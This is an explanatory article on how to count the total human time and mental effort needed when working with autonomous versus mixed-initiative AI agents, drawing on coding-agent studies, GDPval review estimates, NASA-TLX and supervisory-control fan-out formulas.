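# Measuring total human effort when comparing autonomous and mixed-initiative AI systems

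## What are autonomous and mixed-initiative systems, and why compare the human effort they need?

An autonomous AI system takes a task and returns a result without human input in between. In a mixed-initiative system, a person and an AI share the work, and either can start a part of it, steer it, interrupt it or take it over. Someone still has to describe the task to an autonomous system, check the result and fix any faults. A mixed-initiative system needs more attention during the work and may need less afterwards. Because the two need human effort at different stages, comparing them requires counting total human effort, which is all the time and attention that everyone involved spends to get a finished, acceptable result.

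Much of the evidence comes from software development, where people adopted AI agents early. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, such as by editing files or running programs. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of agent actions through the company's public programming interface. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

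### One bug, handled two ways

Suppose a web shop's checkout page rejects valid discount codes, and a developer wants an agent's help fixing it. The developer could hand the bug over by pasting in the bug report and turning to something else. The agent would then search the code, change it, run the tests and return a proposed fix, which the developer would read and try out. The developer could instead work through the bug with the agent. They might first ask where the program checks discount codes, then read that part, suggest a cause, request a small change and test it before going on. The agent might also stop to ask what message an expired code should produce.

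The fix then usually goes into a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project's shared code. Colleagues can read it, comment on it, and accept or refuse it. Agents now write pull requests in large numbers. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) describes a dataset of 932,791 of them from 116,211 code repositories, up to 1 August 2025.

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using Cursor Agent in both ways. The developers worked on 33 open issues (reported bugs and requested features) in projects they already knew. Some gave the agent the whole issue at once, while others split the issue into pieces and had the agent do one at a time. Those who split the issue sent an average of 11.0 prompts per issue, compared with 7.0 for the others, and read the existing code themselves on 83% of issues, compared with 60%.

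Fewer prompts do not necessarily mean less effort. When the agent was given a whole issue and failed, the developer had to understand unfamiliar changes before fixing them, and some developers who had first handed over the whole issue ended up guiding the agent step by step. Kumar and colleagues did not analyse how long each activity took, because they had asked participants to think aloud, so we cannot tell from their study which way of working took less time. The study also dates from early 2025 and used models far weaker than today's.

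"Autonomous" and "mixed-initiative" therefore often describe how someone uses a product on a given day. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani lists features of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, including planning modes and review panes for close work, as well as background sessions and scheduled runs for handing work over.

### Levels of automation

Researchers studied how to divide work between people and computers long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, at a time when nobody could build a robot that did such jobs alone. They proposed intermediate degrees of automation, along with "supervisory control", in which a person assigns tasks to a machine and monitors it.

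*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces their ten-level scale in its usual condensed form. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts first and always informs the human afterwards, at level 8 it does so only on request, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

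Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table covered "a single elemental decisive step" and that later researchers applied it to whole systems. They add that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Fixing a bug takes many steps. An agent might choose its own search terms (level 10) yet wait for permission before running each command (level 5), and no single number describes that job well. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the levels and, according to Canellas and Haga (2020), explained in 2018 that they were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". The scale is still in use, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates its own five levels to it.

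Sheridan and Verplank also predicted that as computers took over some of the operator's functions, the demands on the operator's other functions would grow. If they were right, a measure of human effort has to include the work a machine adds as well as the work it removes.

### When to act, ask or stay out

In the 1990s, researchers who wanted software agents to automate users' chores argued with researchers who wanted better tools under the user's direct control. Mixed-initiative interaction was an attempt to combine the two approaches. Marti Hearst's introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, describes it as a flexible strategy in which human and computer each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time. Other definitions followed, and Jiang and Arkin (2015) found that researchers still had not agreed on one.

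Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gave a precise early account of when a computer should take the initiative. Several of its twelve principles concern the user's time. A system should ask about important uncertainties, but consider the burden of bothering the user needlessly. It should be easy to start and stop. When unsure, it should do less and do it correctly, because undoing a wrong guess takes effort. It should also let the user refine whatever it produces.

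Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut examined the message on the screen and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The choice depended on the expected value of each option:

expected value = *p* × (value if the user wants the service) + (1 − *p*) × (value if the user does not)

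If the system can only act or stay out, acting is better when *p* exceeds *h* / (*h* + *b*), where *h* is the harm of an unwanted action compared with staying out, and *b* is the benefit of a wanted one. Asking is a third option, between these two. The values below are invented and use Horvitz's scale from zero to one.

| Option | User wants the service | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.00 | 0.20 |
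| Ask first | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Stay out | 0.40 | 0.80 |

With these values, the system should do nothing when *p* is below about 31%, ask between 31% and 73%, and act above 73%. If the user is concentrating hard on something else, so that the value of an unwanted action drops from 0.20 to zero, the threshold for acting without asking rises to 80%. How much an interruption harms the user therefore depends on what they are doing at the time, which a count of interruptions doesn't measure. LookOut also delayed its offers after long messages, because Horvitz's measurements had shown that users wanted more time with those before they turned to scheduling.

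Coding agents face the same choice. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautioned that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base a newer scale on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They illustrate each of the five levels with the same agent and the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

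| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises documents on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work in parallel. The user keeps the data analysis, gives the agent the reading, and can take over its part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which literature to explore. The user comments and requests changes, but may have no way to take over. |
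| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs consent, for example for a password or the format of the report. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read an activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Levels 2 and 3 are clearly mixed-initiative, and level 5 is autonomous. At level 1, the person does most of the work and gets help on request. A level 4 run in which nothing needs approval looks the same to the user as an autonomous one. A developer who hands a bug to a coding agent and leaves it to work acts as an observer, though most such tools would still let the developer step in.

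The agent's model and tools stay the same in all five versions, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five roles to sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

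Feng's role names are easy to confuse with those in an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), where "consultant" and "collaborator" refer to the AI. In the earlier scale, an AI consultant helps only when a human calls on it, whereas in Feng's, the user is the consultant and advises an agent that is running the job. Feng's five roles describe what the user does while the agent works, but not how long the user spends checking and repairing the result. There is a separate dispute about whether a level should reflect what the AI does alone or what the person and AI achieve together.

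### Active time, elapsed time and running time

Active human time is the number of minutes a person spends working on the task, excluding stretches when only the AI is running. Elapsed time is clock time from the start of the task to its end, including waiting. The AI's running time is how long the system is at work. The following figures for the discount-code bug are invented. In the handed-over version, the developer writes instructions for 5 minutes and the agent runs for 40. The developer is then in a meeting for another hour, after which they review the fix for 20 minutes and correct it by hand for 10. In the shared version, the developer and the agent work together in a single 50-minute session, and the agent is running for 20 of those minutes.

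| | Handed over | Worked through together |
|---|---|---|
| Active human time | 35 min | 50 min if the developer watches the agent run, 30 min if not |
| Elapsed time | 135 min | 50 min |
| AI's running time | 40 min | 20 min |

The shared session finishes far sooner. Which version takes less of the developer's time depends on what the developer does while the agent runs. People often watch the agent work. In Kumar and colleagues' study, developers followed it live for 84% of their prompts, although the software let them do other things in the meantime.

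Published figures on agents often measure running time. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures don't measure how long the users were busy. Anthropic also contrasted them with an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a human nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The model itself may take much more or much less time.

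Running time still matters for planning a day. *Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026) counts only planning, answering interruptions and reviewing as the human effort a task takes. It excludes running time, but notes that running time governs how many tasks one person can have under way at once.

Counting interventions, meaning human actions during the AI's run, doesn't measure the minutes people spend either, because one intervention can be a click of approval and another a long explanation of how the project works. Among Anthropic staff, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session between August and December 2025, but that alone doesn't show that they spent less time.

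A success rate doesn't measure any of these times. According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), leading agents resolve roughly four out of five real issues from established software projects. In standard tests of this kind, people do nothing after describing the problem. Imagine two agents that each fix 80 bugs out of 100. A developer has to check all 100 fixes, since nobody knows beforehand which 20 are wrong, and then needs an hour to redo each failure. If each fix takes 5 minutes to check with the first agent and 30 minutes with the second, the developer spends about 28 hours in total with the first agent and 70 with the second.

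### Randomised trials and confidence intervals

Researchers need a fair comparison to learn how a tool affects people's working time. Developers who choose to use AI may be more skilled than those who do not, or may save it for easy jobs, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the resulting difference in time to the AI. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the tool, or randomly choose which tasks allow it. With enough people or tasks, the groups are then similar in everything except access to the tool.

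In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students use two coding tools for 40 minutes each, in random order so that practice and tiredness would not consistently favour one tool. GitHub Copilot suggests code and answers questions while the person leads the work, whereas OpenHands is an agent that writes and runs code by itself. With OpenHands, task correctness was on average 35% higher and the students spent about half as much time. This comes close to a direct comparison of total effort, and it favours the more autonomous tool even on tasks the researchers had picked because existing agents failed them when working alone. But the sample was small and dates from spring 2025, no participants worked without AI for comparison, and three of the four authors had positions at the company that makes OpenHands.

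With so few people, luck can shift the result a lot. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers usually give a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Suppose a trial finds that AI cut working time by 20%, with an interval from a 45% cut to a 5% increase. The data are then consistent with either a large saving or a small loss. More data narrow the range. Anthropic saw signs that the rate at which users interrupt Claude Code levels off among the most experienced users, but the intervals for that group were too wide to confirm it.

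The interval accounts only for chance, not for selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. For example, if the developers who rely most on AI refuse to join a trial in which they might have to work without it, their absence can bias the result.

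## Which human time belongs in the total?

How fast someone handles an AI's output depends partly on how much of the job they leave to others. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst looks faster, but leaves the wrong figures in the brief for somebody to deal with later.

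To avoid this, Lijo would follow the work, both with AI and without it, until someone uses the result. Total human effort also includes minutes the job would have needed anyway. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes finding out what a new feature should do, and AI then cuts the remaining work from 120 minutes to 35. The saving is 85 minutes whether or not the total includes the first 20, but including them lowers the time savings factor (the time without AI divided by the human time with it) from 3.4 to 2.5.

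### From the first instruction to the last repair

The total should include all the time people spend specifying the task, including the thinking they do before typing anything. Specifying the task covers deciding what result is wanted, collecting the files, writing the instructions and splitting a large job into pieces an agent can handle. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) lists that splitting as a separate item. Benchmarks usually omit specification time because they start from a finished prompt. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data in the files, and GPT-5 did worse. Somebody had worked to supply those details, and that work is left out if timing starts when the agent does.

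An intervention takes longer than typing a reply. The person has to read the agent's question, recall where the job stood, answer, and then get back to what they were doing. Loosmore gives each interruption its own overhead for this switching. Software logs usually record the reply but not the time spent before and after it.

Time spent monitoring the agent in case it goes wrong should count whenever it keeps the person from other work. This time is easy to omit because monitoring produces no messages or edits. How tiring monitoring is should be measured separately, as mental load.

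Review time should count for every output, including those that turn out to be fine and those the reviewer rejects. A study that stops timing when the AI returns its answer leaves this time out. People also review each other's work, so the total without AI should include the time spent on whatever checking a human-made version would get.

Correction work includes editing the output by hand and telling the agent what to change. A study can easily miss this work when it happens days later, as a new task with its own record. Sometimes the output is so poor that the person starts again by hand. The total then includes the time spent specifying and reviewing the failed attempt, plus the full time to do the job by hand. A study that averages only over successful attempts leaves out all of this time.

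Other people's time counts whenever the result depends on it. For the discount-code bug, that could include the colleague who reviews the pull request and the support worker who answers customers if the fix breaks something else. A study that times only one participant per task will miss this work. Whether AI shifts work to colleagues in practice is a separate question, with its own evidence.

Set-up is work that serves many tasks, such as learning the tool, writing standing instructions for the agent or building automated tests. Loosmore divides the planning effort for a recurring task by the number of times the task runs, and adds maintenance effort if the surroundings keep changing. Five hours of set-up adds 3 minutes to each task if it serves 100 tasks, but 30 minutes if it serves 10. Nobody knows in advance how many tasks the set-up will serve. A study that trains its participants before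 starting the clock counts no set-up.

For this reason Loosmore also proposes dividing all the human work that agents displaced over a period, such as a month, by all the hours the person spent in that period. This avoids assigning set-up to particular tasks. But the hours count when the person works them, while much of the benefit comes later, so a month spent building tests looks bad and the following months look better than they should.

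### Loosmore's leverage ratio

For a single task, Loosmore defines leverage as follows:

leverage = human work displaced / (planning time + interruption time + review time)

"Human work displaced" is the work the agent does in the person's place. A task that displaces two hours of work and takes half an hour of planning, interruptions and review has a leverage of 4 (2 ÷ 0.5). The displaced work is hard to measure because no person did it. Loosmore suggests timing people on matched tasks or asking a panel to estimate the time, and warns that a panel tends to overestimate when the output looks plausible but is subtly wrong.

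Loosmore also claims that each task requires a certain amount of information from the person, who can choose only when to supply it. Whatever the agent doesn't get at the start has to come through interruptions or during review. Suppose the developer doesn't tell the agent what message an expired discount code should produce. The agent can stop and ask, or it can guess. If it guesses wrong, the developer finds the mistake during review and explains then what the message should have been.

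Loosmore offers no measurements for this theoretical argument. It is a persuasive reason not to count only the time spent on the first prompt, but it doesn't show that people should specify everything at the start. Someone might spend 15 minutes anticipating twenty questions when the agent would have asked only one, which would have taken a minute to answer. Loosmore says in one passage that the later phases take more effort, but elsewhere leaves that comparison to field studies. People also can't supply information they don't yet have, and Liang points out that in exploratory work they often discover what they want as they go.

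Loosmore also admits that the framework assumes the task succeeds. If it fails, the person reviewing the result ends up handing over part of the task again, and the ratio has no term for that effort.

### Adding the cost of failure

Let *p* be the probability that the AI's output is acceptable once any interventions are over. Assume for now that review catches every failure and that the person then does the whole job by hand. The average human time per task is:

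expected human time = specification + interventions + review + (1 − *p*) × time to redo

Take a job that needs 120 minutes by hand, with invented figures for the two kinds of system.

| | Autonomous | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 10 min | 10 min |
| Interventions | 0 min | 30 min |
| Review | 25 min | 15 min |
| Success rate *p* | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expected time redoing | 0.4 × 120 = 48 min | 0.1 × 120 = 12 min |
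| **Expected human time** | **83 min** | **67 min** |

The autonomous system looks better by Loosmore's ratio, at 120/35 or about 3.4, compared with 120/55 or about 2.2 for the mixed-initiative system. Counting failures lowers the ratios to about 1.4 for the autonomous system and 1.8 for the mixed-initiative one, which puts the mixed-initiative system ahead. It takes 20 more minutes up front but saves an average of 36 minutes of redoing work.

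If the autonomous system's success rate, *p*, rises and nothing else changes, its total is 35 + (1 − *p*) × 120 minutes. The total falls to 67 minutes when *p* reaches about 73%, and above that rate the autonomous system takes less human time. A better model can therefore reverse the ranking without any change in how people work.

The ranking also depends on how long it takes to recover from a failure. If the person can repair a failed output in 40 minutes instead of starting again, the autonomous total drops to 51 minutes and the mixed-initiative total to 59. With these success rates, the autonomous system takes less human time whenever fixing a failure takes less than about 67 minutes. Studies therefore need to record how long repairs take as well as how often the AI fails.

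Either system can also take more human time than working without AI. Trying one saves time on average only if specification, interventions and review together take less than *p* × 120 minutes, where *p* is the system's success rate. This requires a success rate above 29% for the autonomous system and above 46% for the mixed-initiative one.

How human time grows with the size of the job is less clear. Liang argues that the time spent specifying, checking, correcting and splitting up work grows in proportion to the size of the task, so better agents reduce the human minutes per unit of work, but a job twice as large still takes about twice the human time. If the time spent redoing work also grows in proportion, and success rates stay the same, the ranking in the table holds at any size.

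But success rates may fall as jobs get longer. In Liang's example, each step of a 100-step job independently succeeds 99% of the time, so the whole job succeeds only 37% of the time. A person would have to check the work every 22 steps to keep each stretch at least 80% likely to succeed. That would favour mixed-initiative systems on long jobs, unless the agent corrects its own mistakes.

Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. The simulations use the same assumptions, so they aren't independent evidence. Automated tests could keep checking time nearly constant as a job grows. Liang thinks the theory is most likely to fail because an agent that learned during the task could need fewer and fewer instructions.

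### Errors that review misses

Reviewers don't catch everything. If they catch a share *s* of the failures, the formula becomes:

expected human time = specification + interventions + review + (1 − *p*) × [*s* × time to redo + (1 − *s*) × time lost to a missed error]

The last item is the time people spend finding an error that reviewers missed, undoing its effects and correcting the work. If reviewers of both systems catch 90% of failures and each missed failure takes 10 hours of human time, the autonomous total rises from 83 minutes to 102 and the mixed-initiative total from 67 to 72. The autonomous system would then need a success rate of about 78%, up from 73%, to match the mixed-initiative total.

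Review time and missed errors also trade off against each other. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average time to find an existing error. If *k* is 5 minutes, a 5-minute check finds 63% of errors and a 15-minute check finds 95%. Cutting the review from 15 minutes to 5 saves 10 minutes per task but lets through about seven times as many errors. Real errors may not follow this curve, but some trade-off is hard to avoid.

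In the same model, skipping review makes sense once errors are rare enough. Lijo puts the threshold at an error rate of about 0.85%, assuming an average search time of 5 minutes, a repair time of 10 minutes and a loss of 10 hours for each missed error. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, someone would have to check 352 outputs of the same kind and find no errors. By the definitions used here, that checking is part of the set-up.

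The cost of a missed error is often unknown, so Lijo suggests calculating how high it would have to be to cancel out the time saved:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / extra missed errors per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes up less than 600 minutes of people's time. Lijo applies this calculation to an experiment in which management consultants did a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, the consultants took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% of them got the right answer. With GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, they took 26.2 minutes and only 60.0% were right. GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if each extra wrong answer took up less than about 47 minutes. A client who acted on a wrong recommendation could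 easily lose more than that, so timing only the consultants would have been misleading.

### How review shrank GDPval's estimates

When OpenAI announced GDPval in September 2025, it claimed that leading models could do GDPval's tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Those figures covered only the models' running time and fees, as Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) noted. The GDPval paper also estimates the time and cost when an expert has to review the output and redo whatever isn't good enough.

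Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including finance, medicine and government work. By the experts' own estimates, which other experts checked, the tasks took an average of 404 minutes by hand. Reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes. The researchers measured this from the time graders needed when they first assessed a task. Other experts compared each output with a human's, without being told which was which, and the researchers took the model's win rate, *w*, as the chance that its output was good enough to use. Their formula for a single try is:

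expected time = model's running time + review time + (1 − *w*) × time by hand

For GPT-5 this gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The naive ratio of 90 shrinks to 404/360, or 1.12. If the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts until one succeeds, and each attempt is equally likely to succeed, the expected time is (running time + review time) / *w*. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes, a ratio of 1.39.

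| Model | Win rate | Naive speed ratio | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o had the best naive ratio but the worst ratios after review. Its quick drafts were so rarely good enough that an expert would have been slower with it than with no AI. The estimated cost savings shrank similarly. An expert's work on a task cost an average of $361, and a review cost $86. GPT-5's advantage fell from 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated tries.

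Whether retrying makes sense depends on why an attempt failed. In the earlier example, retrying would reduce the autonomous system's time to 35/0.6, or 58 minutes, slightly less than the mixed-initiative system's 61. But an agent that misunderstood the job may misunderstand it again. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people usually improve the prompt after a failure and review faster as they get to know the task, so their formula may underrate the models.

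Their definition of failure is also strict. Any output that didn't beat the expert's counts as useless, and the expert starts again from scratch. Other graders most often rated the outputs that lost to a human's as acceptable but weaker, and rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. Lijo therefore recalculated the one-try estimate for a range of repair times. GPT-5's speed-up ranges from 1.12 if every failure needs a full redo to 3.56 if repairs take no time. Even a perfect model could not do much better than 3.56 if experts still spent 109 minutes reviewing each output.

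The formula makes the models look better than they should because it leaves out the time spent writing the prompt, the harm from catastrophic mistakes, and the errors that the reviewer misses. It also favors the expert in two ways, by adding no review time for the expert's own version and by assuming that version is always good enough. The 109 minutes is only a rough estimate of review time, since graders ranking several pieces of work are doing a somewhat different job from an expert checking one piece before using it.

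The win rates are now out of date. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts 72% of the time. The essay estimates an average saving of three hours on a seven-hour task with an hour of review. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that model, again counting ties. If ties are good enough to use and GDPval's times haven't changed, the one-try ratio would be about 2.3. Most of the remaining time would be review, so faster checking would save more time than further gains in the score.

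Models newer than GPT-5.5 still produce work that needs correcting when the task is less clearly defined. Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on the everyday work of their own research organisation, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% against the standards Epoch applies to people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though the two in the title led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

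### Should an expert's minute count for more?

So far every minute has counted the same, whoever spent it. This is right for measuring how much human time a system takes up, but it can hide a change in who does the work. Suppose a junior employee on $40 an hour does a job in 120 minutes. With AI, the junior spends 20 minutes on it and a senior colleague on $120 an hour spends 45 minutes reviewing the result. Human time falls from 120 minutes to 65, but the wage cost rises from $80 to about $103. If only the senior colleague can do such reviews, they may become a bottleneck.

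Skill is a weaker reason for weighting minutes. One Useful Thing argues that experts give better instructions, notice more errors and correct them more easily. But those advantages already appear in the total as fewer minutes, a higher success rate and fewer missed errors, so multiplying the expert's minutes by a skill factor would count them twice. It is better to keep minutes unweighted and report them separately for each role. The time without AI should come from people with the same experience as the system's users, because comparing expert users with novices working alone can make a system look very efficient.

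Wages are useful when the decision is about money, such as whether a more accurate but more expensive system is worth buying. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) values the human time that AI displaces at workers' wages and compares it with the cost of making the AI more accurate. It finds that firms often spend least by automating part of a task and keeping people for the rest, because the last gains in accuracy are so expensive. Counting only minutes would not show this, since more accuracy would always look better.

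To convert time into money, Patwardhan and colleagues used the median wage for each occupation, which they acknowledged probably undervalued experts with an average of 14 years' experience. Wages also differ between countries, so the same system could look worthwhile in one and wasteful in another even though the work was identical. For this reason, Lijo reports minutes and money in separate columns, which lets readers apply their own rates.

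Automation can also change wages. Li and colleagues cite work by Autor and Thompson, who found that when automation removes the less skilled parts of a job, the average skill required and the pay both rise, while fewer people work in it. Removing the expert parts has the opposite effect. Wages from before the AI was introduced are therefore reasonable for valuing a few hours saved this month, but poor for estimating what a whole occupation would save over ten years.

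## How can attention and mental effort be measured?

Measuring effort only in minutes treats ten minutes of approving routine commands the same as ten minutes of tracing why a payment sometimes fails. Tracing the failure is harder, and someone who has done that kind of work all morning may work more slowly in the afternoon. Measuring time also doesn't show how much attention a job leaves free. A developer can answer email while an agent works if it needs only an occasional glance, but not if they have to follow every step.

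Running several agents at once makes such differences larger. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers for *ParallelPilot* who regularly worked this way, most often with three sessions open. The developers did so largely to fill the time they would have spent waiting for a single agent. One developer, who ran five or six agents, was nearly always answering an agent's question or redirecting it, and compared this to full-time coding, so an hour of that work contains much less rest than an hour with one agent.

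Every instrument measures mental effort indirectly, through something that usually accompanies it, such as how people say they feel, what else they manage to do at the same time, or where they look.

### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The usual measure is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), they based its questions on studies of activities ranging from laboratory tasks to flying an aircraft. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, normally after finishing the task.

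The overall score in NASA's manual is a weighted average of the six ratings. To set the weights, the person picks the item in each of the 15 possible pairs that contributed more to the workload. Many researchers skip this step to save time and take a plain average, called the "raw" score. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that some studies found a high correlation between the weighted and unweighted scores.

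A plain average can still hide differences between ratings. In this invented example, a developer rates two ways of fixing the discount-code bug from 0 to 100, where a high performance rating means poor performance.

| Item | Handed over | Worked through together |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 40 | 75 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 30 | 60 |
| Performance | 70 | 20 |
| Effort | 35 | 70 |
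| Frustration | 75 | 25 |
| **Raw score** | **42.5** | **42.5** |

The raw scores are identical, although one session was frustrating and went badly while the other was hard work and went well. If the developer thinks frustration mattered most, followed by performance, mental demand, effort and time pressure, the weighted scores are about 58 and 42. The separate ratings are more useful than the raw or weighted totals for comparing the effort two systems need.

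*AgentStepper* (2026) tested a debugger for people who build coding agents. Participants who had the debugger reported a lower workload on all three tasks, but the gap was widest for frustration and for how successful they felt, so the result is weaker evidence of reduced mental effort. The researchers also dropped the questionnaire's physical demand rating, which makes sense for desk work but means that their average rating isn't comparable with one from the full questionnaire.

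Researchers disagree about how good the NASA-TLX questionnaire is. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and concluded that it reliably picked up differences that mattered in experiments. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) found that the original publication reported a test of validity but no measure of reliability and no test of whether the items form the intended scale. Matthews and colleagues (2019) suggest that workload ratings may describe how people perceive themselves, which is only loosely related to what their brains are doing. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, review the questionnaire's theoretical and methodological problems at length.

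The questionnaire measures how demanding the work was, which differs from total effort because a short job can be very demanding. Multiplying the score by the minutes worked would give total effort only if a rating of 80 meant twice as much effort as a rating of 40, and a rating scale does not guarantee that. It is safer to report the minutes and the ratings side by side. The ratings may also be inaccurate because they are self-reports, which have proved unreliable for time as well.

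### Second tasks, eye movements and interruptions

Another approach is to measure how much of a second task people can do at the same time. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes how this could work for someone steering a robot through woodland. The robot's wheels limit its speed, so a better control panel may not get it to the target any sooner. But suppose the user also has to count the finches in the trees. If they count more finches with the new panel and the robot arrives just as fast, the panel must demand less attention. In an experiment the paper cites, people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot, and solved many more problems when the robot steered more of the way by itself. Researchers could do the same with coding agents by giving developers simple sums to do while an agent runs.

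However, the side task adds work. In *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025), a study of training in virtual reality, people who had to do arithmetic at the same time gave much higher NASA-TLX scores, mainly for mental demand and effort. People may also neglect the main job to do better at the sums, so researchers have to check performance on both. The method can only compare systems, though. Solving 30 sums with one system and 20 with another suggests that the first leaves more attention free, but doesn't measure the share of attention that either one takes.

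Eye trackers avoid the extra task. Olsen and Goodrich cite experiments in which people's gaze patterns differed clearly between activities, but they add that eye trackers are hard to use in many real settings. They also point out that nobody can tell from outside whether a user is concentrating or daydreaming. Similarly, a screen recording can show that an agent's changes were open for 12 minutes, but not whether the developer read them.

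The time lost to an interruption is especially hard to see. Researchers often measure the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the person's next action on the original task. Suppose an agent asks ten questions, and the developer takes 30 seconds to answer each one and another 2 minutes to get back into other work. The developer loses 25 minutes in total, but the agent's log shows only the 5 minutes spent answering.

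But the first action after an interruption may come before the person has fully reoriented to the task. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, encountered this problem when they tracked the cursors of people supervising simulated drones. They could see when someone turned to a drone, but not when that person had understood its situation. They suggested physiological measurements or more carefully designed scenarios as possible solutions.

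Of the 16 developers who tested Long and colleagues' software, 14 said beforehand that switching between agent sessions was mentally taxing, and 15 had trouble working out why an agent had made a decision. A measure that stops at the first keystroke would miss much of that work.

### How many agents can one person handle?

Robotics researchers needed to know how many robots one operator could control, and their answer came from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. Olsen and Goodrich called the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out:

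fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A coding agent might work usefully for 20 minutes after each instruction, then need 5 minutes of a developer's time to read its work, decide what comes next and write the next instruction. It takes up 5 of every 25 minutes, or 20% of the developer's attention. The fan-out is therefore 5, because the developer can attend to one agent while the other four work.

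This assumes that the developer attends to each agent the moment it stops. Agents often have to wait, either because the developer is busy with another one or because the developer hasn't noticed. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits an average of 5 minutes, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3. If 3 of those 5 minutes pass because the developer hasn't noticed that the agent has stopped, a reliable alert would bring the fan-out back up to nearly 4.

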